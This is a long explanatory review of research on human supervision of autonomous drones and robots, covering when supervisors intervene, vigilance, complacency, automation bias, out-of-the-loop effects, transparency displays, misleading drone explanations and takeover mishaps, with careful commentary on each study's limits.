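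| Group | People | When they intervened | What prompted them | Area explored, against the robot alone | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 11 | Earliest | Clear signs such as stalling, a nearby obstacle or a return to explored ground | No significant difference | 7.0 |
| Intermediate | 11 | Later, closer to the failure point | Difficulty that lasted after they had given the robot time | Larger | 4.2 |
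| Experienced | 5 | Later, closer to the failure point | Inefficient routes or failures that lasted | Larger | 6.8 |

The novices' explanations suggest that they noticed problems already under way rather than foreseeing them. One said that the robot was stuck near a wall, and another said that it had not moved for some time and that they could have intervened sooner. The robot also hesitated at several places before the failure point, so an early intervention could have been a response to one of those delays. Jiang and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict a failure, and all four maps had a built-in problem, so the experiment provides neither a hit rate for anticipating failures nor a false-alarm rate for runs without a problem.

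Experienced users waited because they knew more about which problems the robot could resolve on its own. One said afterwards that with more patience they might have seen it return to the most efficient task. An intermediate participant followed a rule of thumb of waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. That rule suits a ground robot, but a drone flying toward a crane at 15 m/s covers 150 m in 10 seconds.

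The experienced group did better partly because they waited, and partly because they aimed their waypoints so that the robot turned away from trouble. Novices and intermediates often pointed it in an unhelpful direction, and on the first map both groups sent it into a narrow tunnel without recognising the difficulty. The novices were as confident as the experienced users, although the novices' interventions did no better overall than leaving the robot alone and sometimes reduced its performance. A supervisor's confidence is therefore poor evidence that an intervention will work.

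On the third map, the robot did better alone than with human help. It met no serious obstacle for most of the run, then chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected that choice. Of the robot's faults, this was the most like a drone taking an odd detour. To catch it, people had to understand the robot's plan rather than see the robot stop.

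These comparisons are less certain than their p-values suggest. The published analysis appears to treat all 108 missions (27 people on four maps) as independent, although a cautious person is likely to be cautious on every map. The robot-alone figures are consistent with a single autonomous run per map. The experienced group had only five people, and participants could intervene only once per mission. The result is therefore a reason to expect that knowledge of the robot matters, but not a good measure of how much.

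An intervention with a reasonable aim can still do harm, because the software must continue from wherever the person leaves the aircraft. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) tested this with a simulated drone. A human operator intervened once per flight, either to avoid a collision or to redirect the aircraft towards its destination, and chose when to take over, how long to keep control and how to steer. The software then resumed the flight.

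The researchers counted lost successes, flights that failed when interrupted but would have reached their destination otherwise. The rate was about 65% for a baseline controller with a memory of recent events, and between 21% and 25% for three controllers designed to cope with interruptions. Each controller had 40 interrupted flights.

The operator had instructions to intervene on every flight, so the experiment does not show when a person would choose to. It does show that the value of intervening depends heavily on the software that takes back control of the aircraft. When the researchers used an automatic supervisor that responded to traffic conflicts with partly random timing, the baseline controller lost about 47% of its successes. That loss is smaller than the one with a human operator, but the two set-ups differed in too many ways to attribute the difference to the person.

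### Practice with failures and training in manual control

If experience helps, supervisors might gain it by practising with failures. *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance* examines how heavy exposure to failures affects workload, though its task did not involve a drone. Participants used a joystick throughout to keep a crosshair on a target, while software corrected lights and dials, set radios and managed fuel pumps. In nine of the ten six-minute trials, participants had to take over one, two or all three of the software's jobs when it failed, for one, two or three one-minute periods, or up to half the trial.

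Failures increased workload, reduced trust and worsened performance across the 19 people in the analysis, though some of these measures levelled off with more failure. The performance result comes from the joystick task, which participants did by hand throughout, so it shows how much a failure disturbs a person's other work. Someone could catch every bad dial in time and still let the crosshair drift, or keep the crosshair steady by neglecting the dials.

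The participants had also practised all the jobs manually for 30 to 45 minutes, and after a few trials they had good reason to expect the software to fail. The paper cites an earlier simulation of a lunar landing in which qualified pilots became better at identifying failures as they encountered more of them. Drone supervisors rarely get that practice on the job, which is a reason to provide it in a simulator. Neither experiment shows that the practice would teach people to foresee a failure.

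Another possibility is to teach supervisors to fly by hand. Duke University's *Experimental Overview* describes a plan to compare three groups, totaling 36 people. One group would learn and use manual control with on-screen joysticks. Another would learn supervisory control, setting waypoints for the drone to fly between. The third would learn both but use supervisory control in the test. The researchers expected the extra manual training to make no difference to supervisors in normal conditions but to help them in abnormal ones.

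In the test, the participant flies a drone through a damaged nuclear plant to read a control panel. An explosion then sounds, and the building changes so that the drone can't leave by the route it came in. The participant has to find out what has changed and plan another way out. The test measures how well people understand a changed situation and choose a new plan. Because the drone works normally throughout and the noise alerts participants that something has happened, a good result would be little evidence that they could foresee a failing motor or a wrong altitude reading.

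People who learned manual control, alone or with supervisory control, also took lessons on navigation and on handling emergencies, which the group with supervisory training alone did not take. If the people with both kinds of training got the drone out more safely, the emergency lesson could be the reason. The experiment could not separate its effect from that of joystick skill.

*The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*, by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, probably reports the results of this experiment. More people completed the task with the supervisory interface than with an enhanced form of manual control, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also used hidden Markov models to infer each person's unseen strategy from their sequence of commands. According to this analysis, people trained in both kinds of control were less able to choose the right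 action at the right time than people trained only in supervisory control.

That finding conflicts with the idea that manual training makes a better supervisor. It does not settle the prediction about off-nominal conditions, because it describes how people controlled the drone in general rather than how they handled the explosion. One possible explanation is that people who know two ways of flying bring habits from one into the other. Zhou and colleagues leave open what part trust played. A supervisor who trusts the waypoint system too little may keep correcting a drone that is already doing what it should.

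## How attention fails when the drone usually works

Trusting a drone too much is only one reason a supervisor might miss a failure, though it is a more familiar danger than trusting it too little. Researchers describe four problems that lead to much the same mistake but need different remedies. For example, a supervisor might do nothing while a drone's battery drains too fast.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Why the supervisor does nothing |
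|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | People detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on | After an hour of normal readings, they no longer register the change |
| Complacency | People check automation less than its real reliability warrants | They expect the drone to manage its own battery, so they attend to other work |
| Automation bias | People accept the automation's output over other evidence | They see the low charge, but the software still rates the flight as healthy |
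| Out-of-the-loop problem | People who watch a task instead of doing it lose awareness and skill | They see the low charge but have lost track of how far the drone is from home |

### The vigilance decrement

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long an airborne radar operator's shift should last. His participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or on 1% of its movements, and participants had to report each skip. After the first half-hour, people missed many more skips for the rest of the watch, according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A 30-minute break restored their performance completely. The test measured only detection, because nothing in the pointer's movement gave warning of a skip.

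The size of the decline in detection varies. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, shows results from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just over 50% within 80 to 120 minutes.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. In terms of signal detection theory, people may lose sensitivity or adopt a stricter criterion. They may also have lapses, when they look away or think about something else. One explanation for a stricter criterion is that people start a watch expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn the real rate. If so, a supervisor could become slower to act after weeks without incident, even when well rested.

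The causes are hard to separate because people on watch rarely raise false alarms. Suppose a person starts with a 90% hit rate and one false alarm per 1,000 non-signals, then becomes stricter by half a standard deviation. The hit rate falls to 78%, and expected false alarms per 1,000 non-signals fall from 1 to about 0.2. The experimenter can see the drop in hits but can't reliably measure the drop in false alarms, so the person seems to have lost sensitivity. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani used a method that avoids this problem and found evidence for all three causes. When other researchers applied the method to a larger set of data, lapses accounted for what had looked like lost sensitivity. The review concludes that real losses of sensitivity may still occur in some tasks.

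The remedy for a drone operator's lapses depends on their cause. Clearer displays improve sensitivity, and instructions to intervene more readily relax the criterion, but neither does much for a supervisor whose mind has wandered. That person needs a break or an interruption. In one of Mackworth's conditions, participants performed much better after a telephone message an hour into the watch urged them to try harder. The review attributes the improvement to the interruption, because urging people to pay attention had no effect. Shalev also reports that warning participants of a "danger zone" in which they should expect more signals didn't help. So telling supervisors that a phase of flight is risky may not be enough to make them watch it better.

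Drone failures are also much rarer than skips of the pointer. A supervisor with 32 drones constantly in the air on 12-minute flights would see 160 flights finish every hour. With one failure per 1,000 flights, the supervisor would see a failure about every six hours, compared with 36 skips an hour on Mackworth's clock. In a 1969 experiment, people detected a smaller share of targets when targets appeared less often.

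### Complacency

Complacency can set in before a person is tired, because it depends on how the automation has behaved and what else the person has to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation while software checked for faults. The software missed some faults, and participants had to catch them. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the faults the software missed.

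*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version with 24 people in more detail. Sixteen faults occurred on a set of gauges every ten minutes. The software's reliability was constant for one group and alternated for the other. In the constant group, it caught 14 of the 16 faults for half of the participants and 9 for the rest. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. Everyone knew that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch its misses. After the first 40 minutes, the alternating group caught over 80% of the faults the software missed, far more than the constant group.

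People whose software missed 7 of 16 faults were no better at catching the faults it missed than people whose software missed only 2, even though less reliable software calls for closer checking. The researchers attribute this to people forming a fixed view of a device early on and keeping it as long as the device behaves consistently. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, people used to constant reliability improved but still did not catch up with the others.

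Complacency seems to require that people have other work to do. In the 1993 study, people who only had to watch the gauges caught the software's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. A delivery supervisor has other work, such as following traffic and weather, and the drones behave consistently, so both conditions for complacency are present. But even the best software in these experiments missed one fault in eight. The researchers suggested that complacency could still matter with software that is 99% to 100% reliable, but did not test this.

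Complacency could lead to many more crashes even if the drone's own software handles nearly every failure. Suppose the software handles 99% of failures and leaves 1% to the supervisor. Out of 10,000 failures, 100 would reach the supervisor. If an attentive supervisor catches 80 of those and a complacent one catches 30 (both rates are invented), complacency raises the number of crashes from 20 to 70 with the same software.

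These experiments measured how well people detected faults already under way. In a later study that came closer to testing anticipation, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that identified conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the aid failed near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer controllers spotted the conflict than when they had worked without an aid. Spotting a conflict early requires projecting where the aircraft are going, so relying on a forecast can weaken people's own forecasting. However, the controllers did not have to foresee a malfunction.

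### Automation bias

Even a supervisor who often checks the display can give too much weight to what the software reports. This automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of omission is failing to act because the automation raised no alarm, and an error of commission is following a wrong alarm or recommendation. Jackson and colleagues called these excessive reliance and excessive compliance. Omission errors overlap with complacency, because someone who never checked the other evidence makes the same mistake. Commission errors are easier to attribute to automation bias when the contrary evidence is in plain view.

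In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two groups of people on a simulated flight task, one of which had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was highly reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events that it failed to report, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them. People without it did better at monitoring.

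Professional pilots are also prone to this bias. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so. Yet the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced the engine to idle. What people say they would do is therefore weak evidence of how they will respond to an alert. Later work with two-person crews found that having a second crew member did not reduce the bias.

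Automation bias makes the wrong altitude reading even harder for a drone supervisor to deal with, because they may still believe the steady figure of 275 feet when the camera shows treetops too close. Similarly, a UPS supervisor might leave a drone on its course because a symbol is still yellow, even though the radar positions already suggest that the aircraft will pass too close. In both cases, the supervisor misjudges evidence that is already on the screen. The experiments by Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues did not test whether anyone could foresee the automation's mistakes.

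### The out-of-the-loop problem

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) offered an explanation, still influential in the field, for why someone who has watched a machine for hours would be worse at taking over than someone who was operating it. Bainbridge was a psychologist writing mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from cockpits.

1. Designers automate work partly because they see people as unreliable. They then leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate, including checking the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.
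2. A takeover requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. An operator who is out of practice overshoots, and then can't easily tell whether the fault lies in the system or in their own handling of it. Since something has probably gone wrong already, they need more skill than usual.
3. It also requires up-to-date knowledge of the process. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to build up this knowledge. Someone who has to act immediately must do so with very little of it.
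4. People can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so an alarm has to do the watching. But then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working.
5. The computer has the job because it can decide faster and take more into account. A person therefore can't check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If designers chose the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why they should trust that judgement when the two disagree.

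Bainbridge concludes that automation leaves the operator with a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone controlling the process themselves.

The third step matters most for anticipation. According to Bainbridge, operators who control a process keep predictions and decisions that will be useful later in their heads, rather than raw readings. On this account, looking ahead is part of controlling the process, but a supervisor who only watches has to do it as a separate task.

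The other steps apply less consistently to drones. Loss of manual skill matters little to a UPS supervisor, who chooses from four commands, but it could matter to an inspection pilot who switches between watching and flying. The half-hour limit is too strict if taken literally, because people in the three laboratories still caught about half of the signals or more by the end of their watches. The fifth step is strongest when the computer has all the relevant information. A supervisor who learns from a colleague near the route that a crane has gone up can reasonably overrule the computer if it has no record of the crane.

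Bainbridge also points out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until it is beyond control. If one of a drone's motors weakens, the controller can compensate with the others and keep the flight path straight. The supervisor sees a normal flight until the controller has no reserve power left. Bainbridge recommended that automation monitor the variables it controls for unusual movements and fail obviously. A drone could, for example, warn the supervisor that its motors are working harder than usual before the flight path changes.

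For failures that take only seconds and give no warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. For somewhat slower failures, operators could gain time with responses practised until automatic. She suggested a short spell of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical. She opposed making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. She noted that the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get little practice at work.

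*The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to her argument and criticises specialists for treating variation in human performance as something to eliminate or control. It argues that this variation is an asset on which most of the field's usual solutions depend. For example, a drone supervisor might improvise when none of the standard commands fits the situation. But a supervisor who can rescue a flight this way may still not be able to foresee the problem.

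In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem by automating a navigation task to different degrees and then making the software fail. After the failure, people who had left the task to the software took longer to make decisions than people who had been doing it themselves. They had perceived the situation about as well (level 1 of situation awareness) but understood it less well (level 2). People who kept some control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

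The experiment measured awareness and reaction, not anticipation. Anticipation would probably suffer too, because projecting what comes next (level 3) depends on understanding the present. A drone supervisor might be able to locate every aircraft on the map without knowing which ones have enough charge to reach a second landing site.

### How much to automate

If passive watching causes the problem, more automation should make people worse at handling failures. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues examined this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises as software does more of the work and moves from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. Higher degrees of automation improved performance in normal conditions and tended to reduce workload, but they worsened situation awareness and performance after the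 automation failed. The harm was most likely once the software moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

The UPS system has both kinds of automation, because the supervisor chooses how to avoid traffic but the parachute opens automatically. The meta-analysis suggests that supervisors will cope better with a failure of the traffic display than with a failure of software that normally makes the decision.

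More automation can still be safer overall. Suppose it prevents 10 crashes per million flights but reduces the share of remaining failures that supervisors catch from 80% to 50%. If 10 such failures occur per million flights, supervisors miss 5 instead of 2, so the added automation causes 3 crashes while preventing 10. If 50 occurred, it would cause 15 crashes and make flights less safe overall.

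Jamieson and Skraaning later challenged the meta-analysis with a study of trained operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear plant's control room. They did not find the expected trade-off, which raised doubts about applying results from simpler laboratory tasks to complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested their claim. The disagreement matters for drones because commercial drone supervisors are trained, like the plant operators, but may use much simpler displays and commands.

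### Four hours with little to do

Most of the experiments described so far kept people busy or lasted two hours at most. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had thirty people each supervise four simulated unmanned vehicles searching for targets for four hours. The software required their input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They sat three to a room, and each had a second screen with internet access. The required work took less than 2% of their time, but they found extra things to do and were busy for about 11% of it.

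On average, participants were distracted for almost half of the session. The researchers judged this from video, counting people as distracted when they paid no attention to the display, for instance while reading a book or turning around to talk. The best performer paid at least some attention for most of the session. The runner-up scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it, and four of the top five were distracted for more than a third. Because the runner-up had periodically switched back to the task, the researchers suggested that people can manage distraction by timing their attention well.

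These scores came from finding and destroying targets, so they do not measure how well anyone would have detected a malfunctioning vehicle, let alone foreseen the malfunction. People generally reacted faster to the system's prompts over the four hours, even as they became less able to keep their attention on the task. This does not show how quickly they would have reacted to a problem without a prompt.

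Whether periodic switching is safe depends on the lead time. Suppose a supervisor repeatedly watches for three minutes and looks away for two, so they are distracted 40% of the time. If worsening weather gives nine minutes of lead time, a two-minute gap does no harm. But if a drone is approaching a crane with a lead time of 10 seconds, and the supervisor needs 3.5 seconds to understand the problem, decide and send a command, they have to notice the sign within 6.5 seconds. If the sign is equally likely to appear at any point in the cycle, they will see it too late 38% of the time, even if they notice everything while watching.

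In a follow-up, *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to teach people the runner-up's strategy. They tested nine MIT students in two four-hour sessions each, and in one session they played chimes at varying intervals to bring the students' attention back. The chimes did not significantly affect performance or attention, and some participants found them confusing because they were already watching. The most distracted participant did better than average with the chimes and worse than average without them, but one person's results can't show that the method works, and his own score was lower in the session with chimes, which was also his first.

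The students were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with about 44% in the earlier experiment. They scored as less prone to boredom than the general population on a questionnaire, but these scores did not predict their performance. The experiments differed, but the gap suggests that "almost half" describes one group in one setting and should not be used as a general rate for supervisors. Mkrtchyan and colleagues also put the earlier runner-up's distraction at 45%, rather than almost a third, so the figure for the case that inspired the chimes is uncertain too.

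### Are laboratory watches too artificial?

Critics of vigilance research argue that laboratory conditions cause much of the decline in attention. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes the psychologist Peter Hancock's view that typical laboratory displays are to blame because they bore people and deprive them of a sense of control. Real workplaces may not have these problems. A supervisor who can talk to colleagues, check the weather and change a flight has more to stay alert for than someone watching a pointer in a laboratory.

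Some findings support this view. In a 1958 experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection, and ordinary work often includes such interruptions. Experience can also help. In a 1998 comparison, pilots with about 440 hours of flying detected more automation failures than non-pilots, although both groups showed signs of complacency. *The vigilance decrement* also warns against carelessly applying laboratory results to real work. To measure sensitivity, researchers often design tasks that produce many false alarms or ask for a confidence rating after every response, and real watchkeeping has neither feature.

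Joel Warm and his colleagues reply that even with better displays, automation moves the person from active control to monitoring, which makes a decline in vigilance more likely. Wohleber et al. point out that military drone missions are often monotonous, and Warm and his colleagues found a vigilance decrement in a study of unmanned aircraft. Civilian supervision may be similarly monotonous, since Wing's pilots had a low workload in simulated shifts.

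Giving supervisors short additional tasks can break the monotony, but Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people became complacent when they had other tasks, not when monitoring was their only job. An operator could instead schedule short breaks and have a colleague take over, though the colleague would need time to learn the state of each flight. Even a supervisor who never looks away may not know what the automation is about to do, and some drivers supervising automated cars have crashed with their eyes on the road.

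## Knowing what the drone will do next

A drone can surprise a supervisor who is watching it closely but doesn't know its planned route. Suppose a drone flying at 15 m/s is supposed to turn left at a waypoint 60 m short of its geofence, but keeps going straight. A supervisor who expects the turn can see the mistake within about a second, when the drone is still 45 m, or three seconds, from the geofence. A supervisor who doesn't know about the turn sees nothing wrong until the drone crosses the geofence, because it is flying straight and level.

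A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. Suppose two supervisors watch the same screen, but only one has a mental model that includes the drone's next turn. The other has no prediction to compare with what the drone does, and will recognise only deviations that look wrong in themselves, such as spinning or falling.

A supervisor who notices the missed turn has detected the failure, because the drone is already off its route. To anticipate the failure, the supervisor would have to know before the waypoint that the drone wasn't going to turn, perhaps because the autopilot was holding a fixed heading instead of following the route.

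### Where expectations come from

People who control a machine themselves can predict much of what it will do from their own commands. A pilot who pushes the stick left expects the aircraft to roll left. *Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) describes an old theory that the brain uses its knowledge of the commands it gives to predict the sensations a movement will produce, then compares them with those that arrive. Higher levels of control need to get involved only when the two differ. A supervisor gives no moment-to-moment commands, so their expectations have to come from what they know about the software. This may be one reason for the out-of-the-loop problem.

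A controller's commands can also reveal where a drone is going before it gets there. If the controller sets the drone's speed in proportion to the distance left to fly, then

target = position + (commanded speed ÷ k)

where k is how strongly the controller responds to distance. With k at 0.5 per second, a drone at the 10 m mark with a commanded speed of 4 m/s is heading for the 18 m mark. Someone who sees only its position has to wait to find out. In a simulation based on a similar rule, Gilbert and colleagues found that using the command as well as the position cut the error in estimating the target by about 30%.

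Whether people can use this information is less clear. In the accompanying experiment, ten participants had to identify which of three moving targets a cursor was following. A person with a joystick controlled the cursor in place of the automation. Participants chose the right target 88% of the time when they could feel the operator's joystick movements through their own joystick, 85% when they could only see the joystick move, and 87% when they could do neither. Only the difference between feeling and seeing was statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that feeling the command works better than an ordinary display. It also tested only whether people could recognise a controller's current goal, not whether they could foresee a failure.

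### Automation surprises and mode errors

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its user did not expect, or doesn't do something they did expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on their studies of airline pilots to explain that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the crew's mental model has gaps, and the displays give weak feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next. Crews generally noticed their misunderstanding when the aircraft behaved strangely, for instance by flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then there may not be enough time to recover.

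A drone can surprise its supervisor while behaving normally, for example by taking a sensible detour around a storm the supervisor doesn't know about. And if a drone flies too low because its altitude reading is wrong, nobody may be surprised until it nears the trees.

Many surprises involve modes, the settings that determine how automation responds to commands and conditions. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one. On some drones, for example, a centered throttle stick holds the aircraft's height in one mode but runs the motors at medium power in another, which may make the drone climb or sink. The mode can also change without the supervisor doing anything, as when a low battery makes the autopilot abandon the route.

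In an earlier experiment, described in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had used its flight-management computer on airline routes, and six were about to finish their training. During quiet parts of the flight, the researchers asked the pilots how they would handle a hypothetical problem or what the automation would do next, which few drone studies have asked people to predict.

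Only five of the 20 pilots knew when the display would show that go-around mode was available. This mode makes the aircraft climb away from an abandoned landing. Before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would stop the aircraft if they had to abort at 40 knots. Sixteen said they would pull back the throttles and brake, but left out disconnecting the automatic throttle, which would have pushed the throttles forward again. The other four answered correctly, but one of them was only following what he thought was standard procedure and did not know why disconnecting it mattered. Three of the 16 could describe the relevant settings when questioned after the flight, so they had the knowledge but had not used it in their earlier answers.

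Fewer than six of the pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. Skill in everyday use is therefore poor evidence that someone can predict what automation will do in unusual conditions. A drone supervisor could complete hundreds of normal flights without discovering that they were wrong about what the drone does when the link fails.

Predicting the automation also helps people decide where to look. Sarter and Woods point out that pilots need to know when a mode change is due so that they can check the right indicator at the right time, but they don't need to watch the indicators continuously. Their questions were mostly about automation working as designed, so the results don't show how many pilots could have foreseen a malfunction. Still, a pilot who can't predict the normal sequence is unlikely to notice early when it goes wrong.

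### When the controller is learned

If a controller is written as rules, a supervisor can in principle study those rules, and engineers can check the supervisor's understanding against them. Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* describes how to do this. Engineers write both the system's behaviour and the operator's mental model as lists of states and the events that lead from one to another, and software then searches for a sequence of events in which the two disagree.

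For example, some drones with a low battery can land at the nearest approved pad instead of returning to their launch point, but a supervisor may believe they always return. The search would identify "low battery" as an event after which the drone may not be where the supervisor expects. Designers could then change the display or the training before the difference surprised anyone during a flight.

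A learned controller has no such list. Its behaviour comes from a trained neural network, and nobody wrote down the condition that produces each turn or descent. The designers can still set requirements, such as staying 10 m from buildings, so a supervisor can call a breach off-nominal. It's much harder to tell whether an odd turn well within the limits is a sign of trouble.

Many drones combine rules with learned components. DroneResponse, a search-and-rescue system developed at the University of Notre Dame, uses written rules to move between states such as searching and tracking, and a neural network to detect people in the camera's view. A supervisor may know that the drone will follow any person it detects but be unable to predict that it will mistake a ball for a person.

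Without rules to study, the supervisor has to learn from experience, most of which comes from ordinary conditions. If a controller completes 300 flights without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But if only five of those flights were in mist, the failure rate in mist could be as high as 45% by the same calculation. Both figures assume that the flights are independent. A supervisor deciding whether to trust the drone in mist may well base their confidence on all 300 flights.

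### Showing the supervisor what the automation is doing

One remedy is transparency, which in this field means a display that shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments in safety-critical work, each comparing displays that revealed more or less about the automation. About half of the experiments were military, and many of those concerned drones or other uncrewed vehicles.

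Nine of the studies measured situation awareness, and transparency either improved it or made no difference. In research on supervising several drones, awareness improved when the display showed each drone's past, present and projected flight path. One study of a robot that accompanied soldiers found improvements in both understanding and projection (levels 2 and 3 of situation awareness), which is the review's closest evidence on anticipation. But projecting a working robot's next move is easier than foreseeing that it will malfunction.

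The extra information raised people's workload in only two studies. In the others, workload stayed the same or fell. The information generally improved performance when people had to judge the automation's proposals. Several experiments found that people accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones, and none found that their decisions became less accurate. The effect on how quickly they responded was mixed. People who supervised automation and could intervene also tended to do better with the information, but there was almost no evidence on the performance of people who only monitored it.

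Giving supervisors more information about automation does not always help them. In one series of experiments, showing nuclear plant operators what automated components were doing reduced their workload and helped them respond faster. In a later experiment in the series, with licensed operators, a single automated system ran the start-up of the whole plant. Separate displays of its activities improved neither awareness nor workload, and operators became worse at detecting problems in the plant itself. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not follow both the plant and the automation, and that the extra displays drew their attention away. An autonomous drone is more like the automated start-up than like a single automated component, so its supervisor may also struggle to watch the drone while reading about what it is doing.

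The review could not estimate the size of the benefits because many of the studies reported too few statistics to combine. Twelve of the 17 studies used participants who were not experts in the work, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. In one experiment, the result depended on how awareness was measured. Awareness improved when people were asked factual questions about the situation, but not when they rated their own awareness. The search for studies ended in January 2021. The reviewers describe automation based on neural networks as hard to interpret, and a display can show the planned path of a drone that uses it without showing why the drone chose that path.

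Even displaying the plan may not be enough for people to intervene. In the 2026 robot experiment by Jiang and colleagues, participants could see the planned route, but few corrected the robot's poor choice of tunnel.

### When the drone's account is false

A drone can be wrong about its surroundings, and its explanation of its behaviour will repeat the mistake. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* tested whether people notice. The researchers made five videos of simulated DroneResponse search missions, each about 90 seconds long. Seventy-eight online participants watched one video each, and seven people with experience of flying autonomous aircraft watched all five. The researchers froze each video after a drone had explained its behaviour and asked the viewers what was happening.

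In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and started to track it. In another, a drone reported mist that wasn't there and flew lower and slower. In a third, a drone correctly reported a person. The table shows the average share of questions about the mission that online participants answered correctly, including questions about the weather, the drones' movements and whether the drones' actions were justified.

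| What the drones reported | Seven people with flying experience | Online participants' average score |
|---|---|---|
| A person who wasn't there | Five accepted the sighting | 23% |
| Real mist | All understood the drone's response | 62.5% |
| False mist and a real person, explained briefly | Two noticed that the drone was wrong about the mist | 39.5% |
| False mist and a real person, explained in detail | Five found the person but were unsure about the other event | 32% |
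| A real mechanical failure and a real change of route | Six noticed the failure and said they would take control | 49% |

The study doesn't report how many online participants spotted the false reports. Of the seven participants with flying experience, at most two rejected the false report of a person and two noticed the false report of mist. The same seven did much better when a drone correctly reported that it was failing and a blinking icon prompted them to take over.

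The researchers conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but the experiment can't establish this because it had no comparison video without an explanation. People also had to recognise different things in the video with the false person and the video with real mist. About 81% of online participants who saw the false person checked the camera picture or said they wanted to, and the most common complaint about that mission was difficulty recognising objects on the video. Some of these participants may have looked for contrary evidence but been unable to see it clearly. A sharper picture would help them more than advice to trust the drone less.

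Brief explanations seemed to work better than detailed ones. When two drones reported events at once, 64% of online participants understood both with the brief version and 48% with the detailed version. But only a fraction of the 78 participants watched each video, so this difference amounts to a handful of people. One of the more experienced participants had time to read the details for only one drone.

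The brief version has its own risk, because it can give a supervisor less evidence about a drone's error when the drone is highly confident. The interface left out the detailed explanation in those cases to save the supervisor's attention for doubtful ones. In the brief version of the false-mist video, the mistaken drone was highly confident.

The study measured noticing and understanding rather than foresight, but the three are connected because a drone's reading of its surroundings determines what it does next. A supervisor who sees that a drone has wrongly reported mist can work out that it will descend, and may have time to stop it before it nears the trees. The study could have tested foresight by asking participants, after the freeze, where each drone would be 30 seconds later.

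### Predicting the response to a takeover

A supervisor who decides to take over must also predict how the drone will respond to the new command. A larger team that included the two Notre Dame researchers who made the swarm videos recorded a successful takeover in August 2023. During a test flight, a drone with an incorrect altitude reading headed home towards a waypoint alarmingly close to the ground, and the pilot had to take control immediately. If the throttle had been fully down at that moment, the takeover itself might have caused a crash.

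*HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from its field tests in which a pilot took control by switching to "stabilized" mode while the throttle was down. This mode keeps a drone level but does not hold its height or position. The drone wobbled as it tried to steady itself and landed hard.

On another flight, in spring 2023, the planned route crossed the geofence, and nobody had set what the drone should do there. When the drone reached the boundary, it switched to stabilized mode. The pilot had accidentally left the throttle just above neutral, so the drone climbed rapidly and flew off to the north. The pilot lost track of its path and did not act in time, and the drone reached 734 feet (224 m), above the legal limit of 400 feet.

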